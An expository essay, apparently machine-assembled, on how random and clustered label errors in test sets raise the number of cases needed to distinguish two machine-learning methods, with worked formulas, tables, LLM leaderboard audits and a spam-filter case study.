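# How Label Noise Changes the Number of Test Cases Needed to Tell Two Methods Apart

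## How many test cases it takes to tell two methods apart

Label noise means that some of the answers a dataset records as correct are wrong. Researchers in machine learning compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an answer key, and count how often each method agrees with the key. The people and programs that write these keys make mistakes. A wrong entry can take away a point that the better method earned or give an undeserved one to the worse method, so a researcher with a noisy key usually needs more questions to detect the same difference. The number of extra questions depends on how many the comparison would need with a perfect key, which researchers can calculate using ordinary sampling statistics.

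Suppose two classifiers, A and B, decide from microscope images whether red blood cells carry a malaria parasite. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) also uses this task as an example. Each image and its recorded answer form a case, and the recorded answer is the label. A classifier's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. Suppose that, over all the cells they might be given, A is right 90% of the time and B 91%. The true gap, written δ, is the difference in accuracy if every label were right, which here is one percentage point. A tester can only measure the gap on a finite sample of cells. Even with perfect labels, which the rest of the calculation assumes, the measured gap differs from the true gap because of chance in which cells are sampled.

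### Significance and power

A significance test compares the measured gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce between two equally accurate methods. The significance level, by convention 5%, is the share of equally accurate pairs that the tester is prepared to call different by mistake. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference that exists. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) give 80% as the usual minimum and warn that a significant result does not show that the experiment had high power, because the result may have been luck.

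Suppose first that A classifies n cells and B classifies n other cells. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each score from a method with accuracy p has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. Variances of independent quantities add, so if A and B have accuracies p₁ and p₂, the measured gap between them has variance (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one.

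In large samples the measured gap follows a normal curve centred on δ. At 5% significance the tester calls the methods different when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the gap to clear that bar 80% of the time, the centre of the curve must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the bar, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So δ has to equal 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the unpaired formula:

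cases per method = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

The constant 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842. For A and B, the formula gives about 13,500 cells for each classifier, or 27,000 in all. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample-size calculation, gives a slightly different formula that uses the average of the two accuracies in one term, but the results are nearly the same. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* uses that version and gets 4,724 cases per method for telling 85% from 87%, while the formula above gives 4,722.

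The same arithmetic applies to failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a language model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and another that does so half as often. Telling them apart takes about 4,670 prompts per model, the number the unpaired formula gives. All eight safety test suites in that study are much smaller. Their power to detect this difference ranges from 15% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100.

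### Both methods on the same cases

Most testers give both methods the same cases, so they can compare the answers case by case. This is called a paired comparison. Each case scores +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The cases that score +1 or −1 are the disagreement cases, and their share of all cases is the disagreement rate, d. If B alone is right on 3% of cases and A alone on 2%, then d is 5% and δ is 1%.

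The average score is the share of +1s minus the share of −1s, which is δ. The square of the score is 1 on a disagreement case and 0 everywhere else, so the average square is d. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, here d − δ². Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reaches the same expression from the wins and losses of two models, and shows that two older procedures, the bootstrap and the sign test, lead to practically the same answer. The rest of the argument runs as before and gives the paired formula:

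n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

For A and B this is 7.85 × 0.0499 / 0.0001, or about 3,900 cells, compared with 13,500 for each classifier in the unpaired design. Pairing needs fewer cells because both classifiers score higher on clear images and lower on smudged ones, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared variation. This is why Williams calls paired testing generally more powerful.

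Only the disagreement cases help show which method is better, and McNemar's test, the standard significance test for this design, uses only those cases. If B alone is right on b cases and A alone on c, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and the difference is significant at 5% when the statistic exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96. Among 3,900 cells, the tester can expect about 117 wins for B and 78 for A, which gives a statistic of 7.8. If the tester adds 10,000 sharp images that both classifiers get right, both accuracies go up and the measured gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.28, but the statistic is still 7.8.

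The table gives the number of cases for a few combinations, rounded.

| True gap | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 62,800 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, while doubling the disagreement rate only doubles it. For a fixed number of cases, rearranging the formula and dropping the small δ² term gives a smallest detectable gap of 2.80 × √(d/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) does this calculation for two methods of choosing video frames for a model to answer questions about. Of 200 questions, 18 were answered correctly with only the first method and 17 with only the second. With these 35 disagreements, the smallest detectable gap is 8.3 points.

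The normal approximation is unreliable when two systems disagree on very few items. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has a 322-item test set on which pairs of its five best fine-tuned systems disagree 3.6% of the time. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the smallest detectable gap among these systems is also 3.6 points, while the largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points. The true gap can't exceed the disagreement rate, so a 3.6-point gap would require one system to win every disagreement. An exact test is nearly as strict, requiring one system to win at least 11 of 12 disagreements.

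A tester often does not know d before running an experiment. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired variance is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. Two methods of equal accuracy whose successes were independent would have twice that variance, so under this rule pairing halves the number of cases needed. On a benchmark of 500 cases where both methods score about 80%, the smallest detectable gap under the rule is 5 points. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance, where the variance is closer to that of independent answers.

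*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checks the paired formula on real data. Across 40 comparisons of open language models, the paired formula gave a smaller number of cases than the unpaired one by a median factor of 2.15, close to Wang's factor of two. For three of these pairs, Kotawala then ran McNemar's test a thousand times each on random samples of exactly the size the paired formula gave. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the runs.

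### What real test sets can resolve

*What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998) gave an early answer for handwriting recognizers that misread about 1% of characters. It showed that with at least 10,000 independent characters, a tester can be 95% confident that the expected error rate is at most 1.25 times the measured one, and that a difference between two recognizers of 0.3 times the error rate, or 0.3 percentage points, is significant. Detecting a true difference of that size reliably takes more characters. If one recognizer's true error rate is 1.0% and the other's is 1.3%, an unpaired test on 10,000 characters each will find the difference only about half the time, and 80% power requires nearly 20,000 each.

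Two decades later Card and colleagues found that researchers on language processing had largely ignored statistical power. They examined GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tests, and estimated the smallest gap that each test set could detect against the best system of May 2020. On MRPC, with 1,725 cases, it was 1.62 points, but papers that claimed a new record on MRPC had reported an average improvement of only 0.63 points. On SST-2, with 1,821 cases, the figures were 1.02 and 0.57. Only the larger sets could detect gaps as small as the average claim. On QQP, with 390,965 cases, the smallest detectable gap was 0.11 points and the average claim was 0.36. They estimated that 46% of the past improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power.

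Tests with low power also tend to exaggerate the differences they find. If a tester compares A and B on 500 cells, the standard error is 1 point, as large as the true gap, and the power is about 17%. A measured gap has to reach nearly 2 points to be significant, so every significant result in B's favour overstates B's lead by a factor of about two or more. Anyone who reads only the published successes will therefore overestimate progress.

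Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the same statistics to the evaluation of large language models, where developers commonly printed the highest score in bold without testing it statistically. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Someone who cares only about those exact questions can do without this assumption, but most people who read a benchmark score want to know about the underlying skill. Miller recommends that developers report a standard error beside each score and compare models through paired differences. In the article's example of a sample-size calculation, detecting a gap of 3 points with a paired variance of 1/9, equivalent to a disagreement rate of about 11%, takes 969 questions. Miller concludes from this that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

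Both formulas assume the cases are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related cases. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times as large, a loss of precision equivalent to removing about nine in ten cases. Guyon and colleagues raised the same concern about handwriting and suggested collecting the 10,000 characters from 100 different writers.

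Recent audits show that some leaderboard comparisons use too few test cases to tell two models apart. Kotawala counts a gap as resolved if the benchmark has at least as many cases as the paired formula requires for a gap of that size. Of 40 comparisons among five small open models on four tests, 11 were unresolved. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were unresolved, every gap above 5 points was resolved, and results for the gaps in between were mixed. In one unresolved comparison, two models were 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 cases of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. That difference is just significant under one version of McNemar's test and just misses significance under another. HellaSwag has about half the cases needed to resolve a gap of that size.

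These thresholds do not carry over from one pair of models to another, because the disagreement rate changes. Kotawala looked at the ten best models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 questions. The second and third models were 1.73 points apart and needed 778 cases, while the fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart and needed 5,786. By the paired formula, the disagreement rates for these pairs are about 3% and 26%. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved, and this rose to six when Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions by subject. For the fourth and fifth models, which were 6.6 points apart, allowing for grouping raised the number of cases needed from 432 to 13,621, because most of the difference came from particular subjects.

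On a more crowded leaderboard, few gaps between adjacent models have statistical support. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested 394 such gaps on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks, and found support for three. The typical gap was about a sixth of its standard error. Comparing many models also requires a stricter threshold for significance, because at the usual threshold one in twenty comparisons between equal models will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, allowed for this when comparing nine models on MMLU, an older knowledge test, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant.

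*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer separate them reliably. New benchmarks for AI agents use harder tasks, which keep scores below the ceiling for a while, but these benchmarks are often small. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, has fewer than 100 tasks. Wang doubts that a hard task is more informative than an easy one, even though no one can solve it by guessing. A first success on a famous open problem is informative on its own, but once two methods each solve some of the tasks, their disagreements vary as they would on any other test, and the ordinary formula applies.

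### Where noise enters

Noise can enter a comparison through the test labels, the training labels, the inputs, or the methods' own answers. Martin and Hirschberg (1996) observed in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates II* that when test labels may be wrong, a prediction that doesn't match its label may still be right. Wrong training labels change the methods themselves before the test begins, and a damaged input, such as a blurred cell image, can mislead a sound method. A language model may also answer the same question differently on each attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Some of the resulting error is random and scatters the measured gap around the true gap. This scatter shrinks with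 the square root of the number of cases, so a tester can reduce it by collecting more. Systematic error, or bias, moves the centre of the scatter away from the true gap, and more cases only narrow the error bar around a wrong value. For example, if a developer privately scores many variants of a model and publishes the best, luck in the selection inflates the published lead. A bias that affects both methods equally cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Wrong labels can produce random error, bias or both, depending on which cases they fall on.

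## Random errors in the test labels

Label noise is simplest when it is random, meaning that every case has the same chance of carrying a wrong label, whichever answers the two methods give. The label error rate, ε, is the share of test cases whose label is wrong. Random errors shrink the measured gap between the methods but leave the better one ahead on average, so a tester can make up for them by collecting more cases. The number of extra cases needed depends on how many answers the task allows and on whether the tester compares the methods case by case or only by their overall scores.

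### Tasks with two possible answers

Each blood cell in the malaria example is either infected or healthy. Suppose the technician mislabelled some cells. When A and B give the same answer, a wrong label makes two right answers count as wrong or two wrong answers count as right, so the case still scores 0. When A and B give different answers, exactly one of them matches the label. A wrong label therefore gives the point to the classifier that was wrong, which changes the score from +1 to −1 or from −1 to +1.

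The disagreement rate d therefore stays the same, while the gap shrinks. B alone is right on 3% of cells and A alone on 2%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, B keeps nine tenths of its wins and gains one tenth of A's, for 2.9% of cells. A ends up with 2.1%, so the measured gap averages 0.8 points instead of 1. In general, a true win scores +1 with probability 1 − ε and −1 with probability ε, an average of 1 − 2ε, so the measured gap averages (1 − 2ε)δ. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, derive the same expression for two classifiers and an annotator who all make mistakes independently. In their model, too, the share of tied cases does not depend on how accurate the labels are.

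Putting the smaller gap into the paired formula gives

n = 7.85 × (d − (1 − 2ε)²δ²) / ((1 − 2ε)²δ²)

The noise multiplier is the number of cases needed with noise divided by the number needed without it. The true gap is usually small compared with the disagreement rate, so the second term in the numerator has little effect and the multiplier is about 1/(1 − 2ε)². For several label error rates, the table shows the multiplier, the number of cells needed to tell A from B with 80% power, and the power if the tester uses only the 3,900 cells that would be enough with perfect labels.

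| Label error rate | Noise multiplier | Cells needed for A and B | Power with 3,900 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3,900 | 80% |
| 1% | 1.04 | 4,100 | 78% |
| 5% | 1.23 | 4,800 | 71% |
| 10% | 1.56 | 6,100 | 61% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 10,900 | 39% |
| 30% | 6.25 | 24,500 | 20% |
| 40% | 25 | 98,100 | 9% |

As the label error rate grows, the number of test cases needed rises slowly at first and then steeply. At an error rate of 50%, every label is a coin toss, so the measured gap between the two methods averages zero and no number of cases is enough to tell them apart.

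When label errors are random, a test can detect a gap smaller than the label error rate. If classifiers A and B are 1 point apart and 5% of the labels are wrong, a tester can still tell them apart with 23% more cells than with correct labels. Most wrong labels fall on cells where A and B agree, and these don't affect the comparison. If 10% of the labels on 6,100 cells are wrong, only about 31 of the roughly 610 wrong labels fall on the 305 or so cells where A and B disagree.

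Random errors also do not make false positives more common. If A and B are equally accurate, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree, and randomly swapping which one is marked right in some of those cases keeps the split even on average. McNemar's test will still find a difference between equally accurate methods about 5% of the time, as intended.

If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the smallest gap detectable with a fixed number of cases grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). For a benchmark of 500 two-answer cases where both methods are right about 80% of the time, that gap is 5 points by Wang's rule of thumb, and it rises to 6.3 points when 10% of the labels are wrong. A tester who knows ε can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured one by 1 − 2ε, but this does not restore the lost statistical power, because it enlarges the standard error by the same factor.

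Errors in the test labels stay the same from run to run, so running both methods again on the same cases repeats them. Suppose two methods, A and B, disagree on 50 cases of a 500-case benchmark, and B is actually right on 30 of them and A on 20. If 10% of the labels are wrong, B's measured lead averages 8 cases instead of 10, and is typically about 4 cases above or below that average, depending on which labels are wrong. Averaging many runs of each method reduces the scatter from the methods' own answers, but only new cases or corrected labels reduce the scatter from label errors.

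### Tasks with many possible answers

In a task with many possible answers, a wrong label usually matches neither method's answer. Suppose the right answer to a mathematics problem is 42. B answers 42 and A answers 40, but the key has 24 because someone swapped the digits. Neither method gets the point, so a case that B should have won becomes a tie.

A share ε of the disagreement cases drops out in this way, so the measured gap and the measured disagreement rate both shrink by a factor of 1 − ε. The paired formula has the square of the gap in the denominator and the disagreement rate in the numerator, so one factor of 1 − ε remains in the denominator and the noise multiplier is about 1/(1 − ε). This is the same increase as if the wrongly labelled cases had been deleted. The multiplier is 1.11 at 10% wrong labels, 1.43 at 30% (compared with 6.25 for a two-answer task), and 2 at 50%.

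Multiple-choice tests lie between these two situations. If there are four options and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones, a wrong label on a disagreement case gives the point to the incorrect method a third of the time and otherwise produces a tie. The multiplier is then about (1 − 2ε/3)/(1 − 4ε/3)², which is 1.24 at 10% wrong labels and 2.2 at 30%. It is somewhat higher if the methods often give two different wrong answers to the same question, because a wrong label can match one of them and count as a win for that method. If the person writing the key and the weaker method tend to choose the same tempting wrong option, the multiplier moves towards the two-answer figure.

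Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a formula that covers all of these tasks. Li studies language models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task, but the algebra applies to any imperfect way of marking answers. The formula uses the chance that a right answer is marked right and the chance that a wrong answer is marked right. The first rate minus the second is the Youden index, J. If both methods have the same two rates, the measured gap averages J times the true gap. In a two-answer task the rates are 1 − ε and ε, so J is 1 − 2ε. With many possible answers the second rate is close to zero, and J is about 1 − ε. As long as J is positive, the better method stays ahead on average. Statisticians have long known that errors of this kind shrink the measured gap without reversing it, and Li traces the result to a 1954 paper by Bross.

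Li also calculates how many clean cases would give the same power as a noisy test. This equals the number of noisy cases times the square of the correlation between the measured score on each case (+1, 0 or −1) and the true one. For a two-answer task with a shared answer key, the squared correlation is close to (1 − 2ε)², the reciprocal of the noise multiplier. At 10% wrong labels, 1,000 cases have the same power as about 640 clean ones.

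### Nearly perfect methods

Random errors increase the number of test cases needed far more when both methods are nearly perfect and the tester compares their overall scores. For example, Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that a good spam filter misclassified less than 0.5% of carefully labelled email, while people whom researchers had asked to sort messages into spam and legitimate mail got 3% to 7% wrong. At those rates, the people's labels have about ten times as many errors as the filter's.

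Take two filters with true error rates of 1.0% and 0.5%. If each classifies its own sample of messages and the labels are perfect, the unpaired formula asks for about 4,700 messages per filter. Now let a share ε of the labels be wrong. A filter loses a point when it makes a mistake on a correctly labelled message or gives the right answer on a wrongly labelled one, so a true error rate of e turns into a measured error rate of

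e′ = e(1 − 2ε) + ε

With 5% wrong labels, the filters appear to misclassify 5.9% and 5.45% of messages. The gap shrinks only from 0.5 to 0.45 percentage points, but the number of messages needed to tell the filters apart increases about ninefold. The table compares this with a paired test on the same labels, assuming the two filters make their mistakes independently.

| Label error rate | Unpaired: messages per filter | Paired: messages shared by both filters |
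|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| 1% | 11,100 | 4,900 |
| 5% | 41,500 | 5,800 |
| 10% | 93,000 | 7,300 |

Among 1,000 messages with a 5% label error rate, about 50 labels will be wrong, give or take 7. A nearly perfect filter loses a point on almost every one of them. The real difference between the filters is only 5 mistakes per 1,000 messages. If the filters are tested on different messages, one set might contain 43 wrong labels and the other 57, and this chance difference hides the real one. If they are tested on the same messages, both lose the same points to wrong labels, and these losses cancel when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The wrong labels then increase the number of test cases needed only by the factor of 1.23 from the two-answer table.

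The variance of a single marked answer shows when the unpaired comparison will suffer. It can be split into two parts:

e′(1 − e′) = (1 − 2ε)² × e(1 − e) + ε(1 − ε)

The first part of the variance comes from the method's own mistakes, and the second comes from the labels alone. With 5% wrong labels, the second part is 0.0475. A filter with a 1% error rate has a variance of 0.0099 with clean labels, so the wrong labels contribute most of its variance. The malaria classifiers make about ten times as many mistakes, so the labels add less variance than the classifiers' own mistakes do. For an unpaired comparison of A and B, the number of cells needed per classifier rises from 13,500 to 22,700, a factor of 1.7.

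For a method that is right about half the time, the two parts add up to the variance it had with clean labels, and the multiplier falls to 1/(1 − 2ε)² even without pairing. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a medical example close to this, a trial with 1,256 patients in each of two groups. Software reads each patient's health records to find out whether a conversation about the goals of their care took place. The researchers assumed that 33.5% of the patients in one group would have this conversation. With perfect readings, the trial could detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points with 80% power. If the software missed a fifth of the conversations and reported one for a fifth of the patients who had none, the detectable difference would still be under 10 points. By the unpaired formula it would be about 9 points, as if the trial had lost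 nearly two thirds of its patients. This loss is serious, but much smaller than in the unpaired comparison of the spam filters, which would need about 60 times as many messages if 20% of the labels were wrong.

The unpaired comparison still needs many more cases than the paired test when each question has more possible answers. If 5% of the labels were wrong and both methods were marked wrong on every mislabeled case, telling a 1.0% error rate from a 0.5% error rate would take about 37,500 cases per method with the unpaired comparison and about 4,900 with the paired test.

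With 5% of the labels wrong, pairing cuts the number of messages needed to compare the two spam filters by a factor of seven. Under ordinary conditions it saves much less, and by Wang's rule of thumb it halves the number of cases.

A tester who has run both methods on the same benchmark has the data for a paired test, but readers who see only the published scores do not. Wang points out that the technical report for Llama 3, a family of language models, gives an unpaired 95% interval of around 7 points either side for each score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. Someone who compares two such intervals is treating the models as if they were scored against different sets of wrong labels, when both were scored against the same set.

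The cancellation depends on a shared answer key. When a grader reads each method's answer separately, it can make a mistake on one and not the other. Suppose a language model marks A's and B's answers for each cell and gives the wrong mark 5% of the time, independently for each answer. When both classifiers are right, it will mark exactly one of them wrong 9.5% of the time, which counts as a disagreement. The measured disagreement rate rises from 5% to about 13.5%, and the tester needs about 13,100 cells, 3.4 times the number for perfect marking. A shared key with the same error rate requires only 1.23 times that number.

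Li's formula for the variance of the measured score on a case covers everything between these extremes. In the notation used here it is

J² × (d − δ²) + σ²(A) + σ²(B) − 2c

where σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the variances that marking errors add to each method's score and c is the covariance between those errors. If the grader tends to make the same mistake on both answers, perhaps because solutions to a particular task are hard to judge whoever wrote them, c is positive and some of the noise cancels. If it errs independently, c is zero and none of it does. The hidden tests that check programs in coding benchmarks can produce either kind of error. A test that demands something the task never mentioned may fail every correct program, or only those written in a certain way.

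### Measuring a single error rate

A paired comparison gives the difference between two methods but not the error rate of either. To measure one method's error rate with noisy labels, the tester has to separate the method's mistakes from errors in the labels. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, asked how many noisily labelled cases are worth one perfectly labelled case for this purpose. They assumed that the tester knows the label error rate and that the labeller and the classifier make mistakes independently. According to Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, Lam and Stork estimated the true error rate from the measured one and then studied the variance of that estimate.

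Rearranging the expression for e′ gives the estimate:

e = (e′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The measured rate has variance e′(1 − e′)/n, and dividing by 1 − 2ε multiplies this by 1/(1 − 2ε)². With perfect labels the variance would be e(1 − e)/n. The number of noisy cases equal to one clean case is the ratio of the two:

e′(1 − e′) / (e(1 − e)(1 − 2ε)²)

When 5% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier with a true error rate of 10% has a measured error rate, e′, of 14%, and telling two methods apart takes 1.65 times as many test cases as it would with correct labels. If the true error rate is 1%, e′ is 5.9% and the comparison takes 6.9 times as many.

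| True error rate of the method | 1% wrong labels | 5% wrong labels | 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.06 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| 5% | 1.22 | 2.23 | 3.96 |
| 1% | 2.04 | 6.92 | 15.2 |

Lam and Stork describe the number of noisy cases needed as surprisingly low for realistic error rates. That is fair for a classifier that gets 10% or 20% of cases wrong, since cheap labels can easily cost less than half as much as careful ones, but it is much less fair for a nearly perfect method. When the method and the labels have the same error rate, one clean case is worth slightly more than two noisy ones, and the ratio rises quickly as the method improves further.

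Both assumptions matter more here than in a paired comparison. Suppose a filter's measured error rate is 5.9%. If the tester believes that 5% of the labels are wrong, the estimate of the true rate is 1.0%. If the tester believes that 4% are wrong, the estimate is 2.1%. At 6%, the estimate falls slightly below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. A one-point mistake about the labels can therefore double the estimate or make it negative, and collecting more messages does not correct the mistake. A tester who only wants to know which of two methods is better can run McNemar's test without knowing ε, provided the label errors are random.

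If the labeller's and the classifier's errors are not independent, the data can only put limits on the true error rate. Lam and Stork derive an upper and a lower bound, and Cormack and Kołcz show how wide such bounds can be. For a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% and labels with 6% errors, the measured error rate is 5.5% if all the filter's mistakes fall on mislabelled messages, because each mistake then matches its label and counts as right. If none of them do, it is 6.5%. For a filter with a true error rate of 1.0%, the range is 5.0% to 7.0%, so the worse filter could have the lower measured error rate. Su describes a similar problem in a later study by Holodnak and colleagues, from 2018, which used several labellers per case. Methods for estimating accuracy that assumed independent errors became less reliable as the labellers' errors became more closely related.

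### Seventeen spam filters

Cormack and Kołcz also ran a large experiment that lets us directly compare the two ways of using noisy labels. The organisers of a spam-filtering competition at TREC, a series of evaluations of search and filtering systems, had carefully labelled emails from the energy company Enron. Volunteers later labelled many of the same emails on a website called SpamOrHam. Cormack and Kołcz kept the 80,476 emails with at least two volunteer labels. For each email, they randomly picked one volunteer label as its everyday label and another as an independent second opinion.

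Each set of volunteer labels differed from the organisers' labels on 6.9% of messages, and the two volunteer sets differed from each other on 10%. Cormack and Kołcz inferred from these figures that about 5.2% of volunteer labels were wrong through random error. Two independent labellers who each mislabel 5.2% of messages would disagree on 9.9% of them, close to the observed 10%.

Cormack and Kołcz evaluated 17 spam filters, ranging from simple programs that count words to more complex statistical learners, along with versions designed to cope with noisy training labels. The filters had learned from volunteer labels, which made them less accurate than filters trained on clean labels. Each filter scores how much a message looks like spam and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. They set each threshold so that the filter appeared to make mistakes equally often on spam and on legitimate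 mail. This kept a filter from looking better or worse just because its designer had made it more or less strict.

They first looked at each filter's error rate separately. The table shows the error rates of the two best filters, the one in eleventh place and the worst, with 95% confidence intervals, measured against the organisers' labels and against the second set of volunteer labels.

| Filter | Error rate, organisers' labels | Error rate, volunteer labels |
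|---|---|---|
| Best (tft1-0.5) | 1.82% (1.71–1.93) | 6.76% (6.61–6.91) |
| Second (logbagfm) | 2.08% (1.99–2.19) | 6.88% (6.70–7.07) |
| Eleventh (bogo) | 2.88% (2.76–3.01) | 7.35% (7.18–7.52) |
| Worst (tft1) | 5.99% (5.79–6.19) | 9.71% (9.50–9.94) |

When scored against the volunteer labels, the best eleven filters were within 0.6 points of one another. Cormack and Kołcz listed the 17 filters in order, and each filter's interval overlapped the next one's in all but two cases. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant, but an unpaired test based on the same intervals would find a significant difference in only about 70% of the 136 pairs of filters.

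They then compared every pair of filters with a sign test, which, like McNemar's test, uses only the messages on which the two filters gave different answers. The difference was significant for 82% of pairs with the organisers' labels, and for 90% and 88% with the two sets of volunteer labels. The same filter came first and the same four came last in all three rankings. When a pair of filters appeared in a different order in two rankings, the difference between those filters was never significant. Cormack and Kołcz mention a similar finding from research on search engines, where people often disagree about which documents are relevant to a query, but this has little effect on how the systems rank.

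The formula for two-answer tasks predicts that the volunteers' errors should have little effect. With 5.2% wrong labels the noise multiplier is about 1.25, so the 80,476 messages are about as useful for comparing filters as 64,500 with perfect labels. The formula doesn't explain why the noisier labels separated more pairs of filters than the careful ones. Part of the reason may be that the organisers and the volunteers had somewhat different ideas of what spam is. The organisers called 57.5% of the messages spam and the volunteers 59.6%, a difference too large to be due to chance. The filters had learned the volunteers' idea of spam, so their scores may have differed more clearly when measured against the volunteers' labels. The experiment is good evidence that a tester can rank filters using labels with more errors than the filters make. It can't confirm the exact value of the multiplier,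 because neither set of labels was completely correct.

Cormack and Kołcz used the same paired approach to find out which labels were better. The everyday volunteer label differed from the organisers' label on 5,535 messages. The second volunteer label matched the organisers' label on 4,068 of these and the first volunteer's on 1,467, so the organisers' labels were clearly more accurate. Cormack and Kołcz point out that the deciding labels need not be more accurate than the labels being compared, as long as they are independent and right more often than chance, because the factor 1 − 2ε is then positive. They compared the best filter with the organisers' labels in the same way and found that the filter was more accurate.

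Finding the filters' actual error rates was much harder. The best filter's measured error rate against the volunteer labels was 6.76%. Correcting for random label errors gives a true rate of 1.7% if 5.2% of the labels were wrong, as estimated, but 0.9% if 6% were wrong. Cormack and Kołcz concluded from the two sets of labels that the true rate was likely between about 0.9% and 3.6%.

To narrow this down, they combined the scores of all the filters into a single verdict on each message and used these verdicts as new labels. Measured against the volunteers' labels, the combined labels and the best filter were about equally accurate. Measured against the combined labels, the best filter's error rate fell to 0.85%, with an interval of 0.79% to 0.91%, and every other filter's rate fell too. The interval accounts only for random variation in which messages were sampled. All the filters judge a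 message by its text alone, so they may share mistakes that the combined labels then count as right answers. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge this risk of "group think" but argue that it mainly affects the size of the error rates and that paired comparisons are insensitive to it.

That is reasonable when an outside set of labels settles the disagreements, as the volunteers' labels did in the tournament. It is less convincing when the combined labels serve as the answer key, because their errors are not independent of the filters. Suppose someone invents a filter that recognises spam by the sender's behaviour and catches messages that all 17 others miss. Each of these catches would count as a mistake under the combined labels. A tester could discover this by checking whether the volunteers agree more often with the new filter or with the combined labels on the messages where the two differ, even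 though the volunteers are wrong on one message in twenty.

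## Label errors that fall where the methods disagree

In a task with two possible answers, a wrong label affects the comparison only if the methods give different answers to that case. Random errors are as common on disagreement cases as anywhere else, so the tester can calculate the noise multiplier from ε, the label error rate on all cases. When errors cluster, the tester instead needs ε_D, the share of disagreement cases whose label is wrong, and the multiplier is about 1/(1 − 2ε_D)².

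Suppose a technician has mislabelled 200 of 10,000 cells (2%), and A and B disagree on 500 cells (5%). As before, B is 1 point more accurate than A. The table shows what happens when different numbers of the 200 wrong labels fall on those 500 cells. We assume for now that they fall equally often on B's wins and A's wins.

| Wrong labels on disagreement cases | ε_D | Noise multiplier | Cells needed for A and B |
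|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 3,900 |
| 10 (errors spread evenly) | 2% | 1.09 | 4,300 |
| 100 (half of the errors) | 20% | 2.8 | 10,900 |
| 200 (all of the errors) | 40% | 25 | 98,100 |

The label error rate is 2% in the last three rows, and also in the first if all the errors fall on cells where A and B agree. A tester therefore can't infer much from a dataset's overall error rate about how many cases a comparison needs. The overall rate only limits ε_D to at most ε/d. If 2.5% of the labels were wrong and all of them fell on disagreement cases, half of the disagreements would be credited to the wrong classifier and the measured gap would average zero. If two methods disagreed on only 2% of cases, the same could happen with 1% of the labels wrong.

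Tasks with many possible answers are less sensitive to these errors. Unless one of the methods tends to give the same wrong answer as the key, their multiplier is about 1/(1 − ε_D), which is 1.25 when ε_D is 20% and 1.67 when it is 40%.

### Hard cases

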